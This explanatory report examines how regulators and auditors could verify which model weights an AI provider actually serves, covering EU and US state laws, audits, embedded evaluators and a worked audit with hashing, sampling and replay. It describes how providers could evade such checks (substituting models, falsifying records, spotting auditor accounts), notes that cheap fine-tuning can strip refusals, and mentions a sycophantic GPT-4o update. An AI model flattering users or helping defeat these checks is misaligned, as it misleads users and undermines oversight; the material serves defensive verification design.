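These rules do not yet apply. They were due to apply to most high-risk uses in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats later versions from the same provider as part of one model's life cycle, so GPT-4o before and after its sycophantic update would count as one model. A different company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used for the original.

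A modification can use far less compute than this threshold and still remove a model's refusals. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per weight per token. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would put the threshold at 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning that model on 10 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. The Commission uses the threshold to decide which company has legal duties. It may work well enough for that, but it would be useless for deciding whether a modified model still counts as the same model.

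### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

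The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same trigger. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a safety framework that describes how they decide when a model is modified enough to need a new report.

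In effect, the developer writes its own sameness rule. It could comply fully with either a vague rule or a strict one, under which any change to the weights outside a published list requires a new report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, has the same provision, but the duty to publish a framework starts in January 2028, a year after the duty to publish transparency reports.

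New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state. Both laws require the statement to list the company's names, addresses and contacts and, if the company is private, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. Neither requires the statement to identify a model, so a regulator cannot learn from the statement which weights the company is running.

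The agencies that receive these statements can require additional information in them, so either state might be able to ask for a weight commitment for each deployed model without passing a new law. Developers must renew a statement when the reported information materially changes, so replacing a model would then require a new filing. Developers might object that everything else on the list concerns the company, and a court could agree.

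All three laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer published test results for one model and knowingly served another, identity evidence could help a state's attorney general prove it. An accidental substitution would be harder to punish, because the laws exempt statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

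The audit covers the developer's compliance with the law, not the safety of a particular model, so an auditor could complete it without examining any weights. But part of the audit is checking whether the developer published a transparency report for every substantially modified version. To do that properly, the auditor needs to know which weights the developer served and when. A dated list of weight hashes would be the obvious record to ask for.

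The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Financial auditors usually treat evidence from an independent source as more reliable than a company's own records. If auditors of AI companies adopt the same principle, they should give a hash they computed themselves more weight than a version number the developer supplied.

Auditors may see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, but a developer can insist that they work on its premises and remove nothing. Enrolment can still work if the developer's security rules let the auditor hash the weights on the developer's own computers and leave with only the 32-byte result, though the law doesn't guarantee this.

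The Illinois General Assembly also requires summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". This is the closest any of the three state laws comes to identity evidence. The summary could easily include a hash of the tested weights, so that software could connect the results to a model, but it would comply without one.

New York may follow Illinois with the State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July that would require an annual report from an outside verifier. State officials would have to specify by July 2028 how much access verifiers get, and from 2029 developers could hire only state-accredited verifiers. The bill does not mention identity checks, but the access rules could make them possible. Officials would also have to review the rules each year for gaps in verification, which would let them add a method once it had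 matured.

### The voluntary accord of September 2026

At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to outside audits, in an accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms more critically, as an instruction to companies to "police yourselves".

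Officials met the six companies in December to set dates, as The Jerusalem Post reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

None of the reported commitments is a technical check of which model is running. The control standards would be a good place to add one, because the companies have not finished writing them. A short requirement that each company keep a dated record of its deployed models' hashes would give the new auditors something to examine from the start.

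Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. Illinois can accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own, but only if the federal rules require equivalent independent audits.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

US medical device regulation already has a procedure for software that its maker expects to update. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA recommends that a plan for AI software describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one.

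For example, a plan for software that finds tumours in scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain the software on images from a new scanner, provided that it still finds at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed test set. The retrained model will have different weights, and nobody can know what they will be when the FDA approves the plan.

A list of authorised deployments is stricter, because the auditor has tested and hashed each one. A certificate could combine the two approaches by approving an update procedure and requiring a new enrolment after each update. The provider would send the auditor the new hash with the test results, and the public record would show which earlier version each update came from. Without the new enrolment, a verifier would see only that the old hash no longer matched and couldn't tell an approved update from a substitution.

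The EU's definition of a substantial modification has a similar effect, since it excludes changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment. But a change control plan works best when a few measurements capture what matters, such as the share of tumours found. A chatbot's plan might require refusals to stay above a fixed rate on known questions, but an update could meet that requirement and still make the model more dangerous in some way the questions didn't cover.

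### Auditors inside the companies

Some evaluators already have the kind of access that enrolment requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

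OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

People in these roles could also handle enrolment with little extra work. Someone already testing a model inside the company can compute its hash during the tests, and the company would have little reason to redact the hash.

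Later checks would be harder. Evaluators with access like an employee's would mostly see what the company produces, including internal dashboards and deployment records. These would probably reveal an accidental substitution, but a company determined to deceive could falsify them. To rely less on what the company reports, the evaluators would need to choose responses at random and recompute them on a machine they control. Six people could run such a check every week, but probably not while also doing the research they were hired for.

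METR's staff also lack the legal authority of bank examiners. A bank can't send its examiners home, but METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them. A certificate that depended on METR's checks would need an agreement that the company couldn't end as soon as a check failed.

Neither arrangement automatically extends to other companies that serve the same models. A hospital that buys Claude through Amazon would need evidence from Amazon's servers too.

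### What the AViD workshop judged feasible

In May 2026, the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers for a workshop on what technical evidence outsiders could realistically obtain. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running appeared "technically tractable with current methods" and commercially useful. A developer might want such verification because it would also reveal an insider who had tampered with a model.

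According to the same summary, trusted hardware was not yet practical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes, and many of the other methods were not ready for use at scale. Anthropic had by then promised a prototype for proving which weights produced an output, and it released FlashProve six months later.

Participants also discussed sensors that measure a data centre's power use. Because their readings are coarse, these sensors reveal few commercial secrets, but they would also provide poor evidence of a model's identity. A model and its fine-tuned copy do almost the same arithmetic, so they should use almost the same power.

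In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a harder case, in which rival countries check each other's compliance with a treaty. They expect that verifiers could eventually use features of the chips, devices attached to them and information from staff. But they conclude that, until research makes substantial progress, a determined country could probably get around the technical methods. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner.

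Auditors could also interview a company's staff. Serving a different model under a certified name would normally take several engineers, and any of them might disclose it. Illinois will protect certain employees who report violations of its law. But interviews are a poor way to detect accidental substitutions, because staff may not have noticed them.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a provider wants a one-year certificate stating that its closed model refuses to help build weapons. It serves the model in 16-bit and 8-bit versions, and the certificate should cover both. The provider will not let the weights leave its premises, but it gives the auditor a server in a locked room there.

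| Step | Design that fits | Whom users have to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Safety tests of both versions with their prompts, filters and tools | The auditor | Weeks of expert time |
| Enrol | Hashes of the tested weights and other fixed parts | The auditor | Under an hour of computing |
| Publish | A signed entry in a public log | The log's operator | Almost nothing |
| Sample | Random selection from a record of responses | The provider, for a complete record | Storage and privacy safeguards |
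| Verify | Recomputation with the enrolled weights | The auditor and whoever secures the room | Server time and about a day's work each week |
| Investigate | Exact replay and a hash of the loaded weights | The provider's engineers, in part | Days of expert time |
| Suspend or renew | A new entry in the public log | The body that issues the certificate | Disruption for users, or new tests |

The auditor tests both versions and hashes each one on the test machine, along with the system prompt, filters and serving software. A structured record then links each result to what the auditor tested. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes a format with six parts: the property, a description, how the tester measured it, the result, the evidence (including the tested model's hash) and the conditions. An entry might record that the 8-bit version refused 1,994 of 2,000 dangerous requests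 at a temperature of 1, and include the hashes of the weights and the system prompt.

Zhao also proposes rules for calculating a combined system's safety from the scores of its parts, but these rules can overstate it. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, and a rule that Zhao calls conservative gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. If the pair is right only when both models are right, its true score could be as low as 0.4. The auditor therefore tests the 8-bit version directly instead of deriving its score from that of the 16-bit version.

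The auditor then publishes the hashes in a public log, along with the commitment for a proof system if the provider plans to use one.

Sampling is the weakest part of the process because the provider keeps the record of responses. To stop the provider from altering the record afterwards, the auditor could require it to publish a single hash of the day's entries each night, before the auditor chooses which entries to check. The auditor could also send requests from ordinary customer accounts and later look for them in the record. If the provider leaves out 5% of responses, 60 such requests have a 95% chance of exposing at least one omission. A provider that recognises the auditor's accounts could defeat this, so it would help if customers such as hospitals also looked for their own requests.

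Each week the auditor confirms that the server in the locked room has the enrolled weights, then replays 300 responses on it. Users' questions may be private, so the text stays in the room and only the results leave. If the server has eight chips that rent for $3 an hour each and the replay takes two hours, the computing costs $48 a week, or about $2,500 a year, which is far less than the auditor's time will cost.

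Suppose the test wrongly fails 1 honest response in 1,000. Over a year, the auditor checks 15,600 responses and should expect about 16 false failures. A rule that suspended the certificate after any failure would interrupt an honest service roughly every three weeks. A single failure should therefore lead to a closer look, such as an exact replay of that response.

In week 14, four of the 300 responses fail, all from the same data centre. If false failures occurred independently, the chance of four or more in a week would be about 1 in 3,800. The auditor asks the provider to preserve its records, hashes the weights on the machines concerned and finds an 8-bit version that doesn't match the enrolled one. An engineer explains that the data centre had made its own copy with different quantisation software.

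This is still a substitution, even though it looks like a mistake, because nobody tested that copy. The auditor suspends the certificate for that data centre and tells the affected customers which dates to treat with caution. The provider can restore the enrolled version within hours, or ask the auditor to test the new version and add it to the list.

Other findings would call for different responses:

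| What the auditor finds | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Exact replay reproduces the answer | Keep the certificate and record the false failure |
| An unreported software update, with the enrolled weights | Run a short set of tests and add the update to the list |
| An adapter or fine-tuned copy | Suspend the certificate wherever the provider used it, and test it fully |
| Missing or altered records | Suspend the whole certificate until the provider can explain |

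Missing records need the harshest response, because a provider would have a reason to withhold evidence if it lost less by doing so than by revealing a substitution.

A year of clean weekly checks would be good evidence that the provider kept serving the certified versions. It would not be enough to renew the certificate, because researchers may have found new ways to make the model comply with dangerous requests. The auditor should repeat the safety tests with current methods, but can keep the same enrolment if the weights haven't changed.

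### Would a court accept the result?

If a regulator fined the provider or a patient sued the hospital, the auditor's findings might be challenged in court. Under a 1993 Supreme Court decision, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, US federal judges assess whether scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. They can consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Since 2023, the rules have stated explicitly that the party offering an expert's opinion must show that it more likely than not meets the standard.

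Lawyers also have to show that a piece of evidence is what they say it is. They often do this with a chain of custody, a record of who held an item and what they did with it. Since 2017, the federal rules have accepted a written certification from a qualified person for copied computer files, and the official commentary describes comparing hashes as the usual method.

Hashes are the easiest identity evidence to defend in court because experts accept them. Opposing lawyers would do better to ask where the file came from, since an auditor who hashed a folder the provider prepared can testify only about that folder.

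Recomputation is also a good candidate, because its methods are published and anyone can test them on open-weight models. But researchers measured the error rates on particular models and chips. The auditor would need to repeat the measurements on the provider's own set-up before a dispute arises, and keep to the threshold chosen at enrolment. In the example above, the figure of 1 in 1,000 would have to come from those repeated measurements.

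A cryptographic proof has a tiny error rate in theory, and the opposing party could run the verification program itself. An expert would still have to explain what the proof covers, since a valid proof of one token is little evidence about a whole reply. With trusted hardware, the court would in effect be relying on the chip's manufacturer, so lawyers might demand records of the chip's known flaws and of how the manufacturer protects its keys.

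Activation fingerprints would currently be the hardest identity evidence to get admitted in court. A judge could reasonably exclude Coslett's method because no one has independently replicated it or established its rate of false rejections. This could change quickly if outside researchers tested the method well.

Output tests such as CertClaim have measured error rates, but when substitution is rare, a positive result from a test that may wrongly flag up to 5% of honest providers is weak support for a penalty. The result could still justify a demand for records. Regulators can usually consider evidence that a court would keep from a jury, though a provider may later challenge their decision before a judge.

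The provider's own commitments, such as a published hash and signed records, could become some of the strongest evidence against it. US courts generally allow a party's own statements to be used against it, so the provider would find it hard to argue that its hash and records were unreliable.

### Standards under way

No established standard yet covers the whole process from enrolment to suspension. *AI Identification* observes that two widely used frameworks for managing AI risks, one from NIST (the US standards institute) and one from ISO (the international standards body), provide no technical way to tie a system to a verifiable identity. A company can follow either framework carefully and still be unable to show an outsider which weights it serves.

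Separate groups are working on some of the parts. OpenSSF has a format for signing model files, and OPAQUE's draft Weight Custody Manifest covers the conditions under which a server may decrypt them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has published a general architecture for attestation and been working on public logs for signed statements about software. An auditor could use such a log to publish enrolments and suspensions. European standards bodies are writing the detailed standards for the AI Act, and delays in that work were one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

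The sameness rule may be the hardest part to standardise, because engineers can agree on how to compute a hash without agreeing on which changes should end a certificate. The three state laws currently leave that decision to each developer.
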